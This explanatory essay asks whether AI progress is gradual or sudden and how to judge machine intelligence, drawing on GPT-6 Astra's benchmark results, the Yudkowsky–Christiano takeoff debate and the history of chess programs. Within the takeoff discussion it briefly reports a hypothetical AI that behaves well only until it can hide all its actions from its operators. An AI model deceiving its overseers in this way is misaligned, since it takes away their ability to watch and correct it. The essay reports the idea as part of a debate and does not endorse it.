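# Gradual and sudden progress in software, and how to judge whether a system is intelligent

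## What has to be judged, and two ways of getting it wrong

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Most AI programs have improved in small steps, but occasionally a result has seemed to appear suddenly. People argue about whether a given advance was sudden and whether the program behind it is really intelligent. They often confuse these two questions, though each is settled by different evidence.

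Both came up in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with broad abilities at about human level. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that AGI had arrived, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, the Spanish computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras described the model as a more advanced version of a familiar machine, which generates text and other media by working on the form of language, with no connection to its meaning.

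"Generational leap" is a claim about the pace of progress, and "AGI" is a claim about what kind of thing the system is. One can accept either claim and reject the other. A calculator that became a thousand times faster overnight would be a generational leap, but it wouldn't be intelligent. A machine might also become intelligent gradually, through forty modest yearly improvements.

### Whether an advance was a jump

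Progress here means a gain in capability, which is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. OpenAI found that Astra, with its safeguards off, could write working attacks on well-defended software. The version on general release refuses to, but the capability still exists. Use usually grows more slowly than capability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion and not on sudden breakthroughs (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If they are right, even a real jump in capability need not produce a jump in economic effects.

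Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Plotting the scores of successive systems against their dates gives a trend. A discontinuity, or jump, is a single step that delivers far more progress on a stated measure than expected from the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the extra progress would have taken at the old rate. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year, and next year's best system gains 22 points. The trend accounts for 2 of those points, and the other 20 would have taken 10 years at the old rate, so this is a 10-year discontinuity.

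A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If a score's yearly gain rises from two points to five and stays there, no single year looks remarkable, but after a decade the score is thirty points above the old trend.

The words "on a stated measure" carry a good deal of weight here. Imagine a publisher who prints a program's translations unrevised once they contain fewer than three errors a page:

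| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per page | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of pages printed unrevised | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The translation program's error count fell steadily, by two a year, but the publisher's revisers saw no change for three years and then lost all their work in the fourth. It is therefore pointless to ask whether machine translation "jumped" without naming the measure.

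Astra's scores diverge in much the same way. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one number, its Intelligence Index. Sol scored 60.9 on it and Astra 61.2, both below the 65.7 of a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench Science the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, and on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions, it rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. One could call Astra a minor update or a revolution, depending on whether one looked only at the index or only at ARC-AGI-3.

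But the ARC-AGI-3 comparison has a common flaw. Astra and Sol are language models, which are programs that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A reasoning model is a language model that has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The first came out in September 2024. Both kinds of model run inside a harness, the software that supplies memory, tools and retries, so a test score reflects the model and the harness together.

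*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With this harness, Astra scored 62.7% at best, and 17.5% when the testers set its reasoning effort to low. The other harness uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. The technology site TNW had compared it with the 99.9%, and corrected this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

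Even that comparison somewhat overstates how far Astra moved the whole field. OpenAI's own table lists a rival model, Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%, so Astra gained about 32 points on the best earlier score shown there. That is still a large gain, and ARC Prize called it a "step-function change". But a few weeks before the release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had reported that retained reasoning and condensed histories tripled the score of the older model, Sol. A chart that mixed results from different harnesses would therefore have shown a jump that July without a new model.

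### Four meanings of "intelligent"

People who accept the corrected numbers can still disagree about whether Astra is intelligent, because they may use the word in at least four senses, and good evidence of intelligence in one sense may be no evidence of it in another.

Some people who call a machine intelligent mean that it behaves like a person. They judge this by how people react to it, above all by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation, as in the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. On this view, it does not matter how the machine produces its replies or whether it has skills that never come up in the conversation.

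Others mean that the system performs well at many tasks. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Relevant evidence includes scores on a wide range of benchmarks and records of real work. Testing for breadth requires a list of what to cover. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) draws one up from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and offers it as a starting point rather than the definitive account of cognition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions of this kind can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) raises the more serious objection that performance benchmarks confuse what a system knows with its capacity to acquire and use knowledge. On such benchmarks, a program that has stored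 the answers gets the same marks as one that worked them out.

People who find that objection persuasive tend to define intelligence as efficient learning instead. François Chollet, the AI researcher whose ideas lie behind the ARC tests, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for. Similarly, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that teachers call students gifted more often for learning fast than for knowing a lot. Defining intelligence this way also answers an old suspicion about AI, described in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that when a program solves a task its makers knew beforehand, the intelligence is the programmers'. Judging a system by this definition therefore requires testing it on unfamiliar tasks and measuring how much experience it needed.

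ARC-AGI-3 provides such a count. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra, in the harness built on OpenAI's features, used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. If intelligence means learning efficiency, this is strong evidence of it, much stronger than a score alone would be. But the count covers only actions inside the games, so it leaves out both what Astra absorbed in training and how much money it used. A run at the same effort setting cost about $17,300. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the same sum would have bought about 1,350 human attempts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the worry that a test of this type measures aptitude for one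 class of puzzle. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The remaining meaning of "intelligent" is having the right kind of inner process. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising. They think today's AI agents carry out some parts of this process and only appear to carry out others, and that none of them frames the problem it is solving. López de Mántaras also appeals to process, but a different one, in which he thinks the missing part is a connection between words and meaning. Scores provide little evidence about either claim. The evidence has to come from how the system worked, meaning which attempts it made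 and what it changed after a failure, or from examining its internal mechanism.

There is little evidence of that sort on Astra. During the games it wrote itself notes that recorded objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was pleased by the notes. He thought the model looked like a real advance, but complained that little is known about how it works and that nobody can yet tell how robust this ability is (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). The notes make it plausible that Astra was building models, but they do not show that this ability would hold up outside the games.

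Much of the September quarrel arose because the speakers meant different things. Brockman pointed to benchmark results and Astra's skill at operating a computer, while López de Mántaras pointed to meaning and mind, so both could be right about what they were describing.

### Two opposite errors

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has because it talks like a person. It is named after ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, yet some users confided in it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that this happens because readers have to imagine a mind behind any text to make sense of it, and they do so by reflex even when there is none.

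The AI effect is the tendency to think that a task requires intelligence only until a machine can do it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) calls this the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect.

Each side in a dispute can accuse the other of one of these errors. López de Mántaras wrote that programs such as Astra lead the public to project a thinking mind onto them, which describes the ELIZA effect without using the term. An admirer of Astra might reply that calling it a media generator just after it has mastered unfamiliar games is an example of the AI effect. Neither accusation settles anything until someone shows, for the first, that the program lacks understanding or, for the second, that the critic had accepted the test before the program passed it.

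Turing had noticed the source of both errors by 1948. In the last section of "Intelligent Machinery", he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the properties of the thing. When we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan in it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has found out its rules. Turing had tried a similar experiment with chess, in which a player faced both a human opponent and a person working through a chess program by hand. He reported that the player might find it quite hard to tell the two apart.

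One can read the remark as a warning about bias, which assumes that there is a fact about whether the machine is intelligent and that the observer's training distorts the verdict. Novices overrate the machine's intelligence, and experts underrate it. Gonçalves thinks that Turing expected experts to explain intelligence away, and that this is one reason he wanted ordinary people as judges. Another reading is that the observer's response is part of the concept of intelligence, as it arguably is with "beautiful". In that case there is no verdict independent of all observers, and "error" can only mean judging in poor conditions or with the wrong training.

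On either reading, I think whether finding out the rules should change one's mind depends on which sense of "intelligent" is meant.

Learning a program's rules gives someone who cares about inner process the evidence they lacked. The rules matter to someone who cares about performance only as far as they help predict failures. ELIZA's rules do help, since anyone who knows the script can find a question that defeats it, so a lower opinion of ELIZA is justified by either standard. In contrast, learning how a chess program searches through moves doesn't change its record of wins.

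It makes sense to judge the pace of progress before judging whether a system is intelligent, because identifying a jump takes only a measure, some dates and a trend. Judging the pace means weighing the general reasons to expect gradual or sudden arrival, tracing an advance to its ingredients, measuring the step, and checking whether steady underlying improvement could have produced it. The next task is to judge intelligence, first from conversation and other behaviour, then from ability tests, and then from work done. One needs both judgements to tell whether somebody has changed the standard after a machine met it, and to know how to write a standard down before the next machine arrives.

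## Arguments for expecting gradual arrival, and for expecting jumps

There are general reasons to expect AI to improve in small steps, and others to expect jumps. These reasons affect how much evidence a claimed jump needs, because someone who thinks jumps are rare should check the measurements more carefully than someone who expects one every few years.

The case for gradual arrival has three premises:

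1. Many people are trying to build useful systems.
2. A weaker version of a system is easier to build than a stronger one, so somebody usually builds it first.
3. A slightly weaker version is already nearly as useful.

If all three hold, a fairly good system normally already exists when a very good one arrives, and the new one adds only a little.

Hardly anyone denies the second premise, but it would hold even if the weaker version came only an hour earlier. The first premise suggests a longer gap, because in a crowded field somebody will probably build the weaker version as soon as it becomes possible. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, since a machine with nearly all the parts of an aeroplane may not fly at all.

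### Progress from many contributions

Software engineering offers one reason to doubt that a single idea can produce a jump. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) predicted that no single technique of programming or management would make software developers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided their work into the essential tasks of working out a program's conceptual structure and the accidental tasks of expressing that structure in a programming language and fitting it to a machine. He thought most of the big past gains had come from making the accidental tasks easier.

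If accidental tasks take up a share *a* of the work, removing them all multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). If they take up half the work, productivity only doubles, and a tenfold gain requires them to take up at least 90%. Brooks therefore recommended growing software by adding functions to a system while people run and use it. *The mythical silver bullet* recounts that he reviewed his forecast in 1995 and concluded that it had held.

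Brooks assumed that a new tool leaves the essential tasks to people. His arithmetic would not apply to a tool that worked out the design itself, and if one such tool raised developers' output tenfold within ten years, it would refute the general form of his claim. A tenfold gain from many small improvements would not refute it, since improvements of 26% a year compound to about that much in a decade. His forecast is also about how fast people write software, so even if it holds, a team working at an ordinary pace may write a program that does something new.

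In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, the economist Robin Hanson used economic history to argue for gradual progress. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention would help with the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

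Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) held a similar debate in writing. Yudkowsky claimed that events had refuted Hanson's expectation that each field would need its own AI technology. One of his examples was OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which could attempt translation, arithmetic and programming without separate machinery for each. GPT-3 is good evidence against the need for separate technologies, but weaker evidence against gradual progress, because one general system can also improve in small steps. Hanson's broader view would be harder to defend if one team made an advance that drew little on others' work and that nobody could match for years.

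In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could progress gradually and still reach very high ability. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each suited to some task, including developing new services. The collection could eventually do everything people can do without any one system becoming a superhuman agent. His account depends on specialised services keeping up with a single general system. If one new system made most of the specialised ones obsolete on its release, that would be strong evidence against his account.

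### Gradual does not mean slow

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher on the other side of the 2021 exchange, had made the case for gradual arrival in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from modestly useful to far beyond human ability. Christiano argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the stronger AI arrives. To make the claim testable, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, a pattern he called a "slow takeoff".

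A slow takeoff would not feel slow. World output takes about 20 years to double at the 3–4% annual growth that Christiano quoted in 2021, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can do any work that people do, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3% a year and reaches 100 in year 4.

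| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | 1 | 4 | 11 | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| Total output | 90 | 95 | 105 | 130 | 200 | 403 |
| Growth in total | | 6% | 11% | 24% | 53% | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so Christiano's prediction comes true. Yet AI's share of the economy rises from a tenth to three-quarters between year 2 and year 5.

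Suppose instead that AI output grows tenfold each year. Total output then rises by only about a quarter in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so the prediction fails, even though AI output has grown at a steady rate throughout. Christiano's test therefore partly measures how fast AI grows, and a failure would not by itself show that progress was discontinuous.

A slump can also distort the test. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for breaches of the same rule over longer periods of history. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but had not doubled overall in the previous 1,200 years. He did not count this as a true breach, because output had doubled earlier and then declined between 1100 and 1300.

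*Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, usefully distinguishes the pace of progress from its continuity. Progress is gradual if no single step is large compared with the trend, and slow if the trend is shallow. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them. Companies would need more time to put the systems to work. Three years is very fast for a change of that size, but it could happen without a jump.

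*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* also points out that if one draws both kinds of takeoff on the same graph, the "slow" curve is higher at every point, because weaker systems are already having large effects while the "fast" curve is still flat. Yudkowsky objected when Christiano drew the curves this way, because it assumes that both worlds reach superhuman AI on the same date. Yudkowsky would start the slow curve shortly before the fast one peaks and let it reach the top later. Either drawing is acceptable, but someone who says that a slow takeoff brings change sooner needs to specify which fast takeoff they are comparing it with.

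### A missing ingredient

The simplest argument for jumps is that some systems do very little until the last necessary part is in place. Yudkowsky noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Similarly, no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. This is an argument against the third gradualist premise, since a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect.

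Christiano replied that individual projects do often start working all at once, when somebody adds the right trick, but that the best system in a field rarely improves this way, because the leading teams have already taken the easy gains. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was a jump of a few years' progress, and that it happened because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. If he is right, jumps should occur mostly where people have spent little, and become rarer as spending grows.

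Yudkowsky answered that spending on a broad field may miss the approach that works. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no comparable team was building a system like it. He thought the first dangerously capable AI might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a well-funded industry. He was arguing both that a decisive ingredient exists and that few people are looking for it.

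One can check both parts of the gradualist argument after an advance. If older designs perform nearly as well as the new system when given the same computing power and data, the supposed ingredient wasn't decisive. Christiano expected this of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. He thought it had helped significantly but was not a huge jump compared with making models larger. Conversely, if a cheap idea beat the best system in a well-funded field by many years' progress, the gradualist would have to give up the claim that competition removes large gains.

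### Chain reactions and AI research

A second argument for expecting jumps is that a small change can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. In a nuclear pile, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations with a factor of 0.999, but there are about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. Christiano claimed that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but used the comparison with a pile to argue that the gap might be only a month or an hour.

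The comparison shows that a tiny change in design can completely change the outcome, but not that the change will be quick. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number takes about 693 generations to double. This happens quickly when a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but if each generation were a new AI model released every six months, it would take nearly 350 years. An explosion in AI research therefore requires that the rounds of improvement become short or that the gain per round soon become large. Shortages of computing power or slow experiments could prevent either.

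The feedback here is AI that speeds up AI research, often called recursive self-improvement. Christiano accepted that it could become very fast. He imagined a system that doubled the speed of all AI research, by people and machines together. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into less than two years. This would be a gradual takeoff, though an extremely fast one.

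He rejected the idea that AI would contribute little to research until it could improve itself overnight. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when its ability doubles every ten seconds, rather than when it becomes about as fast as they are. If a system could set off an intelligence explosion within a day, then years earlier another system could have set one off within a month, and the explosion would have started then.

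Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the comparison. He asked when, in prehistory, human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis would be on a graph of "real" AI progress. Christiano suggested the amount of computing needed for a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought such measurements would be interesting but might be unrelated to anything important.

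Here the two views do predict different histories. Christiano's view requires a long middle period in which AI does a growing share of the research and helps substantially while people still matter, and Yudkowsky's requires that period to be very short. Years of partial automation that measurably sped up research would count against Yudkowsky, while a jump within weeks from AI doing very little of the work to doing nearly all of it would count against Christiano. AI already does some AI research, but telling the two histories apart requires knowing how much this speeds up the whole field.

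### From ape to human

The third argument for jumps is that a small change in AI design might have enormous effects, as a small biological change did in human evolution. Chimpanzees and people have similar brains and a fairly recent common ancestor, but only people build nuclear power stations.

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano replied that evolution selected for reproduction rather than usefulness, and a trait that isn't selected for can change abruptly while the selected one rises smoothly. AI developers do work towards usefulness, so they will first produce an equivalent of a chimpanzee that is much more useful than a chimpanzee.

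Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows. Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. If a few changes to a chimpanzee-like brain produced an ability that extends from stone axes to chemistry and metallurgy, then some designs for a mind gain very wide competence from a small addition, whatever evolution was selecting for. He allowed that training a network on huge amounts of data might lead to smoother progress, because such networks learn many shallow patterns across many fields.

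Both points are sound, but they support modest conclusions. Yudkowsky's point shows that such a leap is possible, and Christiano's shows that developers may avoid it, since they have a reason to look for useful intermediate designs. One example is not enough to estimate how often leaps occur. The analogy also works only if the decisive difference lies in the individual brain. Our species existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built a reactor, and Yudkowsky himself says people had to invent ways of thinking that required no new biology. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's reply, describes all these arguments as quite speculative, and its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

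We can judge the ape analogy by watching how AI moves through the range between animal and human generality. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, with each new system somewhat more useful than the last. If such systems keep appearing for years, the analogy becomes a poorer guide to AI.

Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted little that anyone could check in advance. They tried to find a bet on Codex, OpenAI's newly released programming assistant. Christiano expected its income to rise quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he couldn't justify being very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced sharply within two and spread to lots of programmers. He did agree that 10% growth in world output, clearly caused by AI, would look like Christiano's forecast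 coming true. A view that allows for almost any outcome before the final one may still be correct, but it deserves little credit when a particular outcome surprises other people.

### Fast capability and slow institutions

All these arguments are about what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with what happens after systems gain these abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people adopting those products. Each takes time, and they expect transformative effects on the economy to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

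Critics often took Narayanan and Kapoor to be predicting that AI would stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they replied that its effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly. They therefore told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 not to treat it as evidence for this view, or a breakthrough the next day as evidence against it. They did point out that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and the speed of human and organisational change to limit the effects.

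Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the limits being outside the AI system, in law, working habits and organisations, where the system can't remove them by improving its own design. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their essay, asks what happens if they are wrong and AI starts to improve itself. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself.

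Yudkowsky shares their premise. He said in 2021 that a vaccine takes a day to design but years to get approved for sale, and he expected regulation to keep world output on its trend. But he concluded that weaker AI would never transform the economy, and that the first enormous effect would come from a system able to bypass institutions. In May 2026, replying to Thompson in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan noted his observation that economic growth was still average and unemployment below 5%. They had predicted this, but Yudkowsky would also expect it just before a catastrophe, so we can't use ordinary economic figures to decide between the two views.

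In the same reply, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt the technology. A hacking program might improve by only a few per cent a year, but the harm could still begin suddenly when it first gets past a common defence. Similarly, if a regulator approves driverless cars after a decade of steady improvement, thousands may appear on the roads in a month. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has good reason to behave while it can hide only 95% of what it does, but loses that reason once it can hide everything.

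Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would have to show AI overcoming the institutional limits quickly. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, and whether his condition has been met depends on how much setup and supervision "out of the box" allows.

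## Tracing an advance to its ingredients: chess programs and chatbots

General arguments about gradual and sudden arrival can't show what happened in a particular case. For that, one has to take the system apart. Somebody who calls a program "just autocomplete" is making a claim about its parts, and so is somebody who says that it came from nowhere. Four steps test either claim:

1. List the parts, including the hardware, the data and the way people get access to the system.
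2. Date each part by its earliest working use, which is often long before it became famous.
3. Remove one part at a time, or put its predecessor back, and measure how much performance falls.
4. Ask whether anybody had combined the parts before and, if not, what had prevented it.

Most mistakes happen at the removal step, because parts interact. Suppose an old chess program on an old computer has a rating of 2,000. A new computer alone raises this to 2,300, a new program alone raises it to 2,400, and both together raise it to 2,600. If the computer is added first, it adds 300 of the 600 points, but if it is added last, it adds only 200. Both figures are correct, so the computer's contribution is best given as a range of 200 to 300 points.

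The last step matters because old parts can make a new invention. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before anyone sold a suitcase on wheels. If every part of an advance is old, the advance had precursors, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it.

### Chess from Shannon to Deep Blue

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described a design that most strong chess programs still follow. In this design, an evaluation function gives each position a number, mainly by adding up the program's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and subtracting the opponent's. A search then tries each move and each reply, evaluates the resulting positions, and assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. Shannon estimated that following every line to the end of a typical game would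 mean examining 10¹²⁰ variations, so the search has to stop early and rely on the evaluation.

In his small example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The replies below are invented to give those values.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +5 | −7 |
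| C | +2 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

A plain search evaluates all nine positions and picks A. Alpha-beta search picks the same move after evaluating only six. It first evaluates every position in row A and finds that A guarantees White +1. It then finds that the first reply to B leads to −7. Black can choose that reply, so B is worth at most −7 to White, and the program skips the other two replies because B can't be better than A. The first reply to C doesn't rule it out, but the second does, so the program skips the third.

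The saving from alpha-beta search grows quickly with depth. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so looking two moves ahead for each side produces 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta search has to evaluate only 2 × 30² − 1, or 1,799, of them. With this perfect ordering, the same computer can look about twice as far ahead, though in practice the ordering is imperfect and the gain is smaller. Alpha-beta search was a new idea that came after Shannon's paper. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested it to a chess programmer in 1956, and several other people found it independently.

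Shannon also foresaw special hardware. He wrote that a computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit would be much faster but too expensive. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built such circuits in the late 1970s for his machine Belle. Until then, programmers had mostly favoured programs that examined only the promising moves. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, examining every move became the stronger method in the 1970s, once computers were fast enough and search methods efficient enough. *Computer Chess and Search* calls Belle's playoff win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing chess knowledge.

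Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, continued in this direction. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, its chief chip designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), recalls that one of his original goals for its predecessor, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue used 480 custom chips. By then, the idea of search with an evaluation function was 47 years old, alpha-beta search was 41, and chess circuits were about 20. Teams had been entering machines with several processors in competitions since the early 1980s. The combination was new in its size and engineering. A single chip, which took more than three years to design, now did the work of a complete chess machine.

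IBM's supercomputer was probably necessary with the software of 1997. But *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment, replaced that software with Stockfish 8, a much later program, and limited how many positions it could examine. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level with the computing power of a 100 MHz desktop from 1994. The simulation did not cut the memory to what such a desktop had, so it probably overstates how well the old machine would have played. Even so, IBM evidently needed so much hardware because nobody had yet worked out better search and evaluation methods.

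*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 on the processors a buyer could afford in each year. The 2021 processor was about eight times as fast. Hardware accounts for 30–50% of the gain in playing strength and software for 50–70%. Software's share rises over a longer period because each doubling of speed adds less strength than the last. The experiment also shows how a removal test can fail. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, so the result proves that Stockfish was better but not by how much.

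Since then, neural networks have replaced Shannon's other main part, the evaluation function. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Stockfish adopted a small evaluation network in 2020 but kept its alpha-beta search. Learned evaluation was an old idea, since Arthur Samuel's draughts program had adjusted its own evaluation in the 1950s, but the new networks needed computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that, on a slow 1990s processor, the neural engine Leela Chess Zero requires about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level. An engineer in 1997 would therefore have had little reason to use a neural engine, even if one had been available.

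### The rating trend and the 1997 match

The Elo system rates chess players by their results, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points in their games. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. The table gives the best program's rating in some years, mostly from the association's list.

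| Year | 1957 | 1984 | 2006 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the best program | about 800 | 1,631 | 2,902 | 3,558 |

The figure for 1957, roughly a beginner's rating, comes from a graph with no stated source. The evidence is better from 1984. The best rating rose by about 58 points a year until 2006 and 47 a year after that. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no step between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest step, in 2008, was equal to four years. Part of it was an artefact, because the association moved to faster computers at about the time a strong new program took the lead.

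AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the moment when machines overtook humans on the Swedish list to 2006, when a program called Rybka passed the highest human rating. That was about 49 years after programs had reached beginner level. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2005 and a different program, but the disagreement is too small to matter. The public places the moment nine years before Rybka, at Kasparov's defeat in 1997, when a studio audience of about 500 filled the house for each of the six games.

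But the Swedish list can't be used to tell whether Deep Blue was a jump, because it covers only programs on ordinary computers. The team's previous machine, Deep Thought 2, was playing at close to 2,600 by 1995, and Deep Blue's 3½–2½ score against Kasparov suggests a rating of about 2,900. That is a gain of 300 points in two years. At the list's trend, about 115 of those points would be expected in that time, and the other 185 would have taken roughly three more years. Six games are far too few to fix a rating, and a supercomputer project need not follow the trend for home computers, but the gain was probably equal to a few years of progress rather than a few decades.

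Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov felt like an event because the machine won. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, so in fifteen months Deep Blue went from scoring a third of the points to scoring seven-twelfths. This fairly modest change was enough to reverse the result.

### From autocomplete to assistant

The autocomplete on a phone predicts the next word, and the simplest way to do this is to count pairs of consecutive words, called bigrams. In the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", the word "the" occurs three times. "Cat" follows it twice and "mat" once, so the estimated probability of "cat" after "the" is 2/3. A program can write text by drawing each word at random according to its probability of following the previous one. Shannon produced sentences of this type in 1948, two years before his chess paper.

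Counting gives a probability of zero to any word sequence missing from the text, such as "the dog" in the toy text. Using more context makes the problem worse, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and 10¹⁶ sequences of four, most of which nobody has written. The neural language models that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed in the early 2000s avoid this problem by learning a list of numbers for each word. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so a model trained on "the cat slept" will also give "the dog slept" a reasonable probability.

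Translation is next-word prediction with a foreign sentence as extra context. The neural translation systems of 2014 used a network called an LSTM, which processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Long sentences overloaded the memory, so researchers added attention. This lets the network use the whole source sentence for each word it produces, giving more weight to the relevant parts. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, also a translation system, which kept attention but dropped the word-by-word processing, so graphics chips could process all the words of a training passage at once.

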